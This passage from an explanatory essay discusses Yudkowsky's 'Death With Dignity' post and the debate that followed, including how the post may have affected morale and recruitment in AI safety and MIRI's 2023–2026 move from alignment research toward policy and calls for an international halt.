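Yudkowsky replied that people who do this have stopped living in the real world. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because some people faced their situation honestly, improved their chances where they could, and were ready when something unexpectedly went well. He thinks the surprise is much less likely to be the particular one that somebody's scheme depends on.

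Yudkowsky also thought people would not stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they can say that they are doomed if it is true, so they might as well assume it is false. If three such assumptions are independent and each has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.1%. He said that if this kind of reasoning were ever valid, you could use it exactly once.

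Yudkowsky expected schemes to do worse in practice than on paper. He guessed that a plan that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance, while one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. These numbers are only his impression of how hard the field is. He added that desperate schemes are usually harmful, because the people who invent them have learned to dismiss objections, and that such schemes use up resources that more realistic work needs.

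Yudkowsky applied the rule in the comments. One reader suggested using no-holds-barred propaganda to persuade people to halt the supply of computer chips and shun researchers who make AI more capable. The reader admitted the odds were low but hoped to gain time. Yudkowsky asked how likely the world was to survive even with three or six more years. He thought the plan was to do something bad after which everyone would almost certainly die anyway. When the same reader suggested making humans more intelligent, Yudkowsky doubted there was enough time but was in favour of starting, because it seemed "a bit more dignified".

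Yudkowsky's next questioner wanted to lie to keep people calm, or to raise money by exaggerating how much hope there was. Yudkowsky answered that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate. If a real opportunity appeared, they would have to persuade everyone they had deceived that they were now telling the truth. He also thought that people who deceived others would probably have deceived themselves too, and so would be less likely to notice the opportunity.

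He also rejected silence. He had tried for some time to avoid alarming people, and he did not think it had worked. He wanted people to be able to discuss the danger plainly, even if some reacted badly. But he asked readers not to wail about doom in public, since this would lead others to associate the belief with a lack of self-control.

His remaining prohibition was on abandoning ethics in desperation. His example was robbing a bank to give money to the poor. He said some people who think about the consequences immediately consider the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, and what happens to a society where people do this. Others see only the money reaching the poor, and treat everything else as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. Yudkowsky told the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

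He also asked why anyone would break their moral rules for a plan that would not even save the world. This is persuasive if you share his pessimism, but it gives little reason for restraint to someone who thinks a ruthless plan has a good chance of working. His warning about overlooked consequences applies to that person too. Even a committed pessimist has a reason to be careful. Their best hope is that they have misjudged the situation, and if they have, a drastic act could wreck a future that was going reasonably well.

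### Which parts were a joke

The last questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really became that desperate. He tells the questioner to decide what to believe by working out what is true.

Several readers could not tell what Yudkowsky meant. One said that if he really did think the situation was this desperate, they would count the answer as a lie unless he clarified it. Someone replied that a false statement is not a lie if everybody knows it is false, and the first reader asked what exactly everybody was supposed to know. The question was fair, since people who had not followed Yudkowsky's earlier writing had no easy way to tell.

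Bensinger cleared up most of the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. The title and the last answer were jokes. The rest honestly described Yudkowsky's views at the time, not ones he might hold later, and a way of thinking that he found motivating. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* supports this, since the critic who wrote it had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all the same things on other days.

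The "0%" was not literal, and the post gives no exact p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bensinger told another reader he would be "shocked beyond shocked" if Yudkowsky put the chance of success as low as one in a billion. He could imagine Yudkowsky believing it was one in 100,000, though that was much lower than Bensinger's own estimate.

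MIRI had not adopted the post as policy either. Bensinger said that the largest part of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought success was very unlikely and would act on that view. But MIRI did not require its researchers to share this pessimism or think in terms of dignity, and they could choose their own research without Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it would become more hopeful if the situation improved.

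Pessimism at MIRI was not new. In 2014, according to the *Financial Times*, Soares thought there was only a 5% chance of programming good enough safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger said Soares's estimate rose to at least 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative mood impressed him. It fell again as the political situation got worse and he lost confidence in some of the important people he had met there.

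To show that MIRI's staff did not all agree, Bensinger cited a survey he had run about a year before the post. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied, according to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. Five of the respondents were MIRI researchers, who answered the second question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", so these answers are not estimates of the chance of extinction. The second question was about losses caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. That includes a future in which people survived but an AI system with the wrong goals controlled nearly everything, but not one that people ruined by using obedient AI systems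 badly. Someone who answered 66% could therefore still have thought the chance of a good future was well below 34%.

Two of the five answers therefore imply a chance of success below 5%, while the other three allow a much higher one. So not everyone at MIRI thought humanity had almost no chance. The answers do not show what a typical MIRI researcher believed, because only five people replied, and Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they answered.

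Bensinger had complained about the title before Yudkowsky published the post, and he still thought it was a mistake. He also later regretted the line about a preview, because it sounded too plausible to work as a joke.

### Whether it amounts to giving up

A commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote one of the best-known replies. They argued that, whatever the odds and the best course of action, making dignity the goal was "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. They said they would not work as hard for dignity as for a future worth having, such as a "catgirl volcano lair". If humanity did survive, they did not want to look back on having aimed for a good death.

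The first imaginary questioner in Yudkowsky's post asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting. Yudkowsky answers that this would hardly improve the odds of survival. But AI_WAIFU objected to the effect of the words, which Yudkowsky could not change by defining them differently. Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the factual claims unchanged.

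Bensinger liked both the post and the reply. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from losing touch with reality, while AI_WAIFU was trying to stop them from losing motivation. Both dangers seemed real to him, so he advised people to try each attitude and keep whichever worked for them. Neither Yudkowsky nor AI_WAIFU had much evidence, beyond their own experience, about which attitude helps people do better work.

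One commenter raised a different objection, that nobody should devote years to a project with almost no chance of success, however much is at stake. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your money and promises a huge reward that you think almost certainly doesn't exist, but the reward may be so large that, even multiplied by its tiny probability, it is worth more than the money. The commenter thought this became a serious worry for altruistic projects with less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and withdrew the objection for chances above 1%.

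Bensinger agreed that people should give up if the odds were low enough, but he thought that threshold was far below any realistic estimate of the chance of solving alignment. In his view, even a 1 in 1,000 chance was well worth pursuing when the whole future was at stake. Yudkowsky had written "0%" and given no other number, so readers could not tell whether his own estimate was above the commenter's threshold.

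### Playing to your outs

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but argues for a different name. People usually associate "dying with dignity" with terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, an association the post describes as depressing. Its replacement, "playing to your outs", comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win.

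Suppose your opponent will win next turn unless you draw one particular card from the forty left in your deck. You should play so that you win if you draw it, even if this makes your position worse in the other 39 cases, because you lose those anyway. A good player can do this without believing the card will come.

This is very close to the reasoning that Yudkowsky forbade. The critic told readers not to bet everything on one unlikely scheme, and said that playing to their outs might mean spending most of their time looking for outs. But the critic also thought that any successful plan would probably need several things to go right. You could reasonably work on one of them even if you doubted that the others would go right. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, as long as you remember how doubtful the others are.

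Other commenters objected that card players know what is in their decks, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. If you mistake your own plan for the only out, you may take a drastic step that ruins someone else's better plan. A hundred people playing to different outs could also work against each other. One commenter added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves alignment, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. The critic thought this concern was legitimate but worried more that too few people were trying to make good plans.

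The best defence of "dignity" in that discussion was that people may recognise a sensible action more easily than a small change in the chance of survival. If every plan seems to leave the chance at zero, you can't rank plans by their chances, but you may still see that one is more careful and honest than another. Similarly, a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are can still tidy up the code. This works only if the actions a person considers dignified are also the ones that help. Someone who thinks it undignified to make a fuss or look strange would choose badly.

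Another commenter thought that people who had accepted the danger early would be calmer if a chance to avert it appeared shortly before AGI arrived. Someone else had needed to mourn for a time but did not want to feel that way in daily work. They suggested that many readers who had absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings would now do better to think about outs.

### Conclusions without a model

Readers also complained that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme conclusion without explaining how he reached it. One of them, Evan Gaensbauer, wanted to know what had made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. Gaensbauer also said that Yudkowsky had dismissed most other alignment research without telling the researchers what to do instead, and that some of them felt abandoned.

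Bensinger pointed to the debates that MIRI had released a few months earlier to explain its leaders' views. The debates were so long that few people had read all of them, and he admitted that MIRI should already have collected its main conclusions in one place. He suggested that people who wanted something to do could look for new approaches to alignment, find ways to make AI systems easier to understand, or build teams that could run large experiments if a promising idea appeared.

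Yudkowsky did not want people to demand more justification for a high p(doom) than for a low one. Both are claims about the world, and if only pessimists have to defend theirs, they may keep quiet. This is a good reason to question optimists just as closely, but he was still responsible for explaining a conclusion that he wanted other people to plan around.

One commenter had read a private draft that listed Yudkowsky's reasons. They said they would have given up several months of their life to read it, and they thought the post was much less useful. Thomas Kwa later confirmed that the draft had become *AGI Ruin*. So for two months the public had the conclusion and the advice without the list of arguments, which only a small group had seen.

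Another reader asked Yudkowsky how much of his pessimism came from expecting AGI soon, how much from the difficulty of alignment, and how much from doubting that developers would all use a solution if someone found one. The answer affects what people should do. If lack of time is the main problem, they should try to delay AGI. If alignment is too hard for 5,000 researchers to solve in fifteen years, a short delay or a recruitment drive would help much less. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky was more confident about the difficulty than about the date. He quoted an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky had declined to name particular years because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions.

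## Effects on morale and recruitment

Yudkowsky's post may have changed how people working on AI risk felt, whether people joined or left the field, and whether MIRI could hire. These effects don't have to go together. A reader might feel much worse after the post yet start working on alignment because of it, and MIRI might stop growing for reasons unrelated to despair.

### How readers felt in 2022

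One commenter wrote that the post had "literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. They thought such guidance could also help research, guessing that 10% to 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by facing the idea every day. They admitted that they didn't know much about researchers' states of mind, so the guess is not evidence of how common the problem was.

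Another reader felt they were "going crazy" when they saw how many upvotes the post had. They had not enjoyed it and did not expect it to make them happier or more productive. Someone else expected the post to strongly demotivate and psychologically harm some people, but still thought Yudkowsky was right to say what he believed.

Other readers became more determined. One had just read a research report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, and thought the report's plan for using a solution made little sense. After reading Yudkowsky's post, they concluded that nobody knew what to do, and this "finally convinced" them to try to solve alignment. A second reader decided that they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky "is not a god" and was rather happy that they might live to see a utopia.

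The reader who had finally been convinced planned to spend four days thinking about how to express human values mathematically. They lived in Europe, knew of no alignment organisations there, and expected the work to remain a hobby. Another commenter suggested helping to teach an introductory course or hosting dinners for people with the same interest. The reader's commitment was small, and they commented too soon after reading the post to show whether it would last.

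These comments are good evidence that the post affected some people strongly in each direction, but a poor guide to how many, because readers who felt indifferent or quietly discouraged had little reason to comment. Most LessWrong readers had also encountered Yudkowsky's ideas before, so they may have reacted differently from a student who had just heard of alignment.

Some commenters worried more about the effect on people outside the community. One said his brother had decided not to worry about AGI because he considered Yudkowsky an alarmist and the community "culty". The brother was reacting to older controversies, so his case shows that Yudkowsky's reputation could put people off, not that this post did. Another commenter thought far fewer people would believe in the danger if Yudkowsky had never written about it. Both could be right, since Yudkowsky may have persuaded many people and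 put off others who could have helped.

### Fears about desperation

A few readers responded to the post with drastic ideas, despite its warning against desperate schemes. One wanted to revive plans that people had rejected as too risky, arguing that "a cornered rat should always fight". Another could imagine a world war being good, because the two sides would destroy each other's data centres and chip factories.

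*Death and Desperation*, a LessWrong post, argues that the idea of dying with dignity could push vulnerable people towards violence. The community encourages its members to act on the world's problems, which has led many of them to take up safety research. But people who think their families are about to die may take the same advice as a call to violence. Bombing a data centre would probably not stop AI, but someone who believed nothing else would work could see it as the only hope. The post is most concerned about people who are lonely, anxious or depressed, feel they have little to lose, and dream of saving humanity.

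This is a plausible account of how someone might become violent, but it describes no actual case. It also gives no reason to think the word "dignity" adds much to the danger. Anyone who sincerely expects AI to kill their family has the same motive, however the idea was phrased to them. The writer suggested offering vulnerable members support or a way to help others, but did not know how to do this in practice.

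### Help for people who struggled

The most detailed answer to the request for mental-health guidance came from a member of the climate protest group Scientist Rebellion. Activists in the group had become so depressed that they could no longer act, and the group came to see this as one of the main threats to its work. It set up training sessions and teams to address the problem. Members asked themselves which activities had drained them, which had given them energy, and what they would need to change to keep going for another ten years.

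The activist reported that people did not need optimism to find the kind of hope that makes them act. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's advice to keep working without expecting to succeed. But the activist was judging from experience in one movement. Climate activists can also slow the damage even if they can't prevent all of it, which is much more than Yudkowsky offered his readers.

By 2026, people worried about AI could also join programmes designed for them. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, planned to prioritise AI safety workers in its next round. Its operations lead said that earlier participants, mostly from other charitable fields, might have gained four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a very large gain if a controlled trial confirmed it.

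Demand for such help was surprisingly low. Rethink Wellbeing said its main difficulty was reaching people, even though the programme was free. A professional coach who had spent ten years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from its members in nearly five years. People may not have known about these services, or may have thought they had no time for them.

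### The strain in later surveys

In a June 2026 interview with Rodriguez (2026) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Clearer Thinking founder Spencer Greenberg described a survey of people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. The median respondent reported six different psychological problems, and 52% said such problems made them at least moderately less effective.

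| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The most common complaints are ones people might make in any demanding office, rather than hopelessness or fear of death. This weakly suggests that belief in doom does not cause most of the distress. However, some people may find it hard to switch off because they expect a catastrophe, and some of the complaints come from people working on animal welfare, who have no professional reason to expect one.

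A commenter compared these results with surveys of young academics, collected with a chatbot's help. In one survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety liked to attribute their distress to the importance of their work, when long hours and competition for status might explain much of it.

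Someone replied that academics have low pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money, so if people in AI safety are just as anxious, perhaps the subject is to blame after all. In a further reply, someone questioned whether AI safety jobs are more secure. Many newcomers go from one short fellowship to another, each lasting a few months, and some then live on short grants. Among 18 former fellows of one programme, about a third were doing independent research five months after their funding extension ended, and 17% were unemployed.

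*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, written by someone who spent the summer of 2026 at the shared office Constellation, reports "a fair amount of burnout" there, so the problem persisted four years after Yudkowsky's post. But neither this account nor Greenberg's survey can link the problem to the post, and no comparable survey predates April 2022. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, people estimated how likely a catastrophe was but did not report how they felt.

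### Pessimism among people who stayed

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* provides better evidence of how optimistic alignment researchers are. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, and about two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

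Only about 40% of them had been in the field for two years or more. Most of the others must therefore have joined after about the spring of 2022, when Yudkowsky, the field's best-known founder, published his post saying it would fail. Many of these newcomers shared his doubts about the field's progress, so people can evidently be pessimistic about the field and still want to work in it.

But AE Studio could not survey people whom pessimism had kept out of alignment research. Suppose ten people read that alignment is almost hopeless, and four decide to work on it while six choose another career. A later survey of alignment researchers can reach only the four who work on it despite their pessimism.

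In early 2026, few leaders of the field were as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. The organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The median of the 59 published answers was 25%, and only nine were 70% or higher. The organisers had chosen whom to invite, and one critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety.

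### Whether people entered the field

According to a recurring estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | about 100 | about 500 |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 |

The analyst found organisations partly with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. Some of the numbers are clearly wrong. The analyst listed ten people doing technical work at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there said it had about 18. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with 40. Many university researchers who work on safety are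 missing. These errors partly cancel out, and they are too small to explain all the growth.

In 2022, the analyst fitted a curve to the earlier data and predicted 484 technical researchers by 2025. The new count was 620, 28% more than predicted. Some of the difference may come from a more complete list of organisations. Still, if the post had driven a large part of the field away, the total should have fallen below the earlier trend, but it rose above it. The field therefore did not collapse, though it might have grown more, or less, if Yudkowsky had not written the post.

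Too much else happened in those years to isolate the post's effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and MIRI later credited it with helping to make extinction a respectable subject, including among policymakers. Earlier that month, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, along with a fund that had been paying for AI safety work. AI companies and governments were also creating jobs. Three organisations that test AI models, METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, all date from 2023 and account for 100 of the people in the 2025 count. The creation of these jobs doesn't show the mood of the people who took them.

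### More applicants than places

Acceptance rates at training programmes are another measure of interest. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. The programme grew over that period, so the number of applicants must have grown much faster than the number of places.

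MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the newest figures, which cover the summer of 2026. Of 2,203 applications, 1,991 passed an automated screen, 804 reached the stage at which mentors review candidates, and 126, or about one in 17, led to an offer.

Discouragement could be common without changing the size of the field, because so many people compete for places. Suppose pessimism kept away one in ten potential applicants to MATS in 2026. Without it, about 2,450 people would have applied instead of 2,203, but MATS would still have had places for about 120. The number of fellows would have been the same, though MATS might have selected different and perhaps better people.

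An experienced researcher can supervise only a few beginners, so many organisations hire mainly people who need little supervision. The leaders who met in 2026 thought that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding the field back. That can be true even with thousands of applicants, if few of them can lead a project or teach others. Discouraging one senior researcher could therefore matter more than discouraging many students, a difference that a headcount would not show.

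People also have to stay in the field after training. MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. For a separate analysis of what alumni do, MATS used an opt-in survey and cautioned that the data were "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". If the 75% rests on similar data, it is probably too high. It is also little help in explaining why the others left. They may have been discouraged, found a better job or failed to get a grant.

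### How someone could measure the effect

Monthly records from 2022 would be more useful than yearly totals, which could also reflect FTX's collapse about seven months after the post and ChatGPT's release a few weeks later. If introductory courses kept dated applications, someone could compare the spring and summer of 2022 with the same months of earlier years. A sudden change in the first few weeks of April would suggest that the post had an effect. Later changes would be harder to interpret because Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June, and that longer list might have discouraged the same readers even more.

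To measure the post's effect on morale, researchers would have needed to survey the same people before and after April 2022. They could then have compared those who read the post with those who did not. But people who were already anxious about AI may have been more likely to read it, so readers might have ended up more anxious than non-readers even if the post had no effect.

A teacher could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new students to three groups. The first would read Yudkowsky's post, the second would read the same factual claims without any talk of dignity or death, and the third would read an introduction to alignment that gave no odds of survival. A year later, the teacher would ask how the students were doing and count how many had applied for alignment work. Any difference between the first two groups would come from the wording, which is what AI_WAIFU had objected to.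 A difference between the second and third would come from the pessimistic claims.

Such an experiment would need care, since the post made at least one reader cry. It would also measure the effect on today's students, who are used to public talk of AI catastrophe, and the post may have shocked students more in 2022.

### From theory to experiments

Newcomers in the mid-2020s mostly did experimental work. In the 2025 count, the active organisations classed under agent foundations had eight full-time staff between them, compared with 122 at those classed under interpretability. The analyst put each organisation under a single heading, so the count misses theorists in mixed groups or working alone, but including them could not plausibly make the two areas similar in size.

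Researchers' preferences matched this pattern. AE Studio's respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave), and least excited about theoretical approaches. AE Studio thought people might favour interpretability and evaluations because they bring measurable results and prestige quickly, and it warned against concluding that theorists should stop. It had an interest in defending theory because it was pursuing neglected approaches that it expected to count as theoretical.

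The applications to MATS in 2026 show more interest in theory than those staff numbers would suggest. Applicants could choose several tracks.

| | Applied | Received an offer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical track | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory track | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |

Nearly a third of all MATS applicants chose theory, either alone or with other tracks. Because the tracks overlap, some of the 36 may have received offers to do experimental work. "Theory" at MATS also covers more than MIRI's agent foundations. Even so, newcomers did not generally refuse to consider theoretical research.

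The supply of mentors may have mattered more. In a 2025 online discussion, a MATS representative said the programme had increasingly moved from theoretical to empirical mentors and research plans, and that many mentors now cared mainly about whether a fellow could do machine-learning research. An applicant with no technical background described how hard it was to find a mentor who would let them simply think about intelligence and challenge their ideas.

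A mentor in the same discussion observed that even if mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows gain more from a project they can show to an employer. A fellow who spends three months testing a language model usually finishes with results and some code, but one who spends that time trying to define agency may have only a page of notes and a better sense of what is confusing. The mentor had started choosing fellows who would be happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

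MIRI's failure could have contributed to the shift by making theoretical research look unlikely to succeed. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the arrival of language models that anyone could experiment on, and of companies that would pay people to do so. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, lists "an overreliance on overly theoretical argumentation" among the movement's most commonly named mistakes, along with putting people off by pushing "weird or extreme views". Both complaints would fit MIRI, but the first is about how the movement argued, and someone could make it while still believing in theoretical research. The interviewer also sought a wide range of opinion rather than a representative sample.

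### MIRI's own hiring

In 2018 Soares predicted that secrecy would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, but MIRI came close to its hiring target by early 2020. He could still have been right, because the team might have grown faster or included better people if candidates had been able to read about the work. MIRI did not publish how many people turned it down, or why.

After MIRI stopped prioritising the 2017 programme, it had less need for engineers. MIRI reported in 2024 that its agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and that it "didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". In those years it gave only small-scale support to what remained of the 2017 programme. The halt in growth began more than a year before the "Death With Dignity" post.

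People were still asking to work at MIRI. MIRI wrote that it often directed researchers and engineers to Redwood Research if they did not obviously fit its own "far more unusual and constrained research niches". It also helped to set up a shared office for Redwood and other organisations. Redwood did experimental work on present-day AI systems. MIRI's leaders expected this kind of research to fail, but they thought somebody should try other approaches, and MIRI had little work for these people.

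After the 2017 programme ended, MIRI again needed researchers who shared its unusual taste in problems, and it was also short of managers. Secrecy may have made both harder to find, but it does not explain why MIRI turned away ordinary engineers who were willing to join.

The post did not end recruitment for theoretical work either. Kwa's team began working with Soares five months later, knowing how pessimistic he was. But the team was small, and its members may have been the people least bothered by pessimism.

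### Whether to keep recruiting at all

By 2024 MIRI's leaders had a more basic reason not to recruit researchers. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to make humans smarter and leave alignment to those smarter humans. Even a motivated student who accepted this would have little reason to train as an alignment researcher.

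A June 2025 forum post was titled "Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical AI safety careers?" The answer depends partly on how much time remains before AGI. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years. On that estimate, someone who began five years of training then would have had about four years to use it. If political work could delay AGI, it might be worth more than those four years of research, and the delay would also give other researchers more time.

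The leaders who met in 2026 also leaned towards advocacy and policy. When the organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy ranked near the top, while only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. But the question was about additional resources, and technical research had already received much of the attention for years. The answers therefore don't show that the leaders wanted existing researchers to leave.

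The MATS representative expected AI systems to take over some of the work of running experiments. This might make people with theoretical ideas more valuable, because AI agents could test those ideas for them. If so, students who had moved from theory to experiments to get a job might have chosen the skill that was easier to automate.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update opposed giving up on new theorists. They thought only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of those shared the same basic assumptions. They compared this to late nineteenth-century physics, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, because they assumed that something in the universe must be at absolute rest. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness"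 would stop people from trying to question the assumptions behind alignment research in the same way.

The comparison shows that discouragement would do the most damage in agent foundations. If pessimism had kept five people out of that work, a total of 1,100 people would barely have changed, but the organisations still doing it in 2025 had only eight full-time staff. The comparison does not show that an Einstein will emerge in alignment, since many problems remain hard after people change their assumptions.

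## MIRI's move from research to policy and public argument, 2023 to 2026

In 2018 Soares wanted MIRI to concentrate on research and leave persuasion to others. In 2023 MIRI began to make persuasion its main work. Bourgon, who had recently taken over from Soares as chief executive, explained the change in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update.

### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI's leaders had lost even more hope in a technical solution. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. They now thought it more plausible that developers could build a dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms, which would leave alignment researchers very little time.

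People outside the field took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME magazine that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, also warned publicly about AI that year. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and other public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests for their p(doom).

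In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had refused to consider a worldwide agreement not to build AGI. MIRI had since grown slightly more hopeful about politics and less hopeful about research. It still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

Comparing the two approaches' chances of success is enough to justify the change. MIRI gave no numbers, but suppose it had once given alignment research a 1.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe and an international halt a 0.5% chance, and later revised these estimates to 0.5% and 2%. It should then move most of its effort to the halt, even though the halt would probably fail.

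MIRI's evidence for its new hope mostly showed that the public and politicians were paying attention. Millions of people can read an article without agreeing with it, and a senator can ask for p(doom) without committing to vote for anything. MIRI partly allowed for this by arguing that even if governments were not ready to halt AI, early policy work could prove useful after a serious AI disaster that people survived. Its fallback was an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decided to.

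In 2018 Soares complained that outreach took time away from research, but that complaint is much weaker if you expect the research to fail. He had also said that outreach was no longer what MIRI did best. The response to the TIME article probably did more to answer this second point than pessimism about research did, because it suggested that MIRI could reach people who had never heard of alignment.

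### The new priorities

MIRI listed three objectives, with policy first. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. The second objective, communications, supported the policy work by making it easier to discuss the danger openly. The third, research, still included some alignment work, as well as work to support the other two.

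MIRI is a charity, and its American tax status limits how much it can promote particular policies. It planned to work closely with organisations that were freer to campaign.

A commenter on the update worried about relying too much on the claim that alignment is hard. If researchers appeared to make progress over the next few years, the commenter argued, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other arguments, even if the progress was not real. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it is wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects too. A MIRI staff member agreed, and added that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought someone might solve alignment in time. For this person at least, the case for a halt depended on the same technical pessimism that Christiano and others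 disputed.

### Disagreements over research

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the update. She agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought that research was still its comparative advantage after that. She wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments, who could help work out, for example, how a regulator should measure a model's safety. MIRI could also use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards, she thought.

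Thiergart thought government scientists, regulators and the people running AI companies needed strong technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected to achieve more by persuading companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

She seems to have been right about the pace of regulation. In April 2026, more than two years after the update, Senator Bernie Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion" in the Senate about AI as an existential threat. That autumn, MIRI noted that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential industry slowdown. This fits her view that companies might move first, though it is unclear whether technical arguments or public pressure did more to persuade them.

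Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic about research than Thiergart was, since they wanted to leave alignment to people with enhanced minds. One possible enhancement is uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running it as a computer program.

Soares also saw a practical advantage for regulators. If governments halt AI development, officials eventually have to decide when it is safe to continue, which would be very hard to judge. It is easier to tell whether an uploaded brain works properly or a person has become more intelligent, and Soares thought the risks of uploading and enhancing intelligence were far lower.

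Some readers wondered why MIRI did not work on uploading directly. One answer was that uploading is probably decades away and dangerous AI might be only a few years away, so the halt has to come first. Another reader doubted that uploads would be safe, arguing that even a kind person might destroy humanity by accident if they ran fast enough to live through millions of years and had vastly more power than anyone else. If uploading does take decades, Soares and Yudkowsky need a halt that lasts through many changes of government, which is harder to achieve than one that gives alignment researchers a few extra years.

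### What became of the agent foundations team

MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024, a few months after the update, and continue its work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team within MIRI but no longer expected its research to produce significant results in time.

Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would handle its money and legal status. They decided it was best to part ways, and praised the team for a "true attempt" at one of humanity's most important problems.

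Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it. The decision process and then his search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. A little over a month after leaving, he still had no funding and had set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he intended to.

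One reader of MIRI's announcement asked why an organisation calling for a halt would stop supporting the research that a halt was supposed to make time for. The reader argued that even if smarter humans took over the problem, they would benefit from what earlier researchers had worked out. Bensinger replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research and might fund more. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

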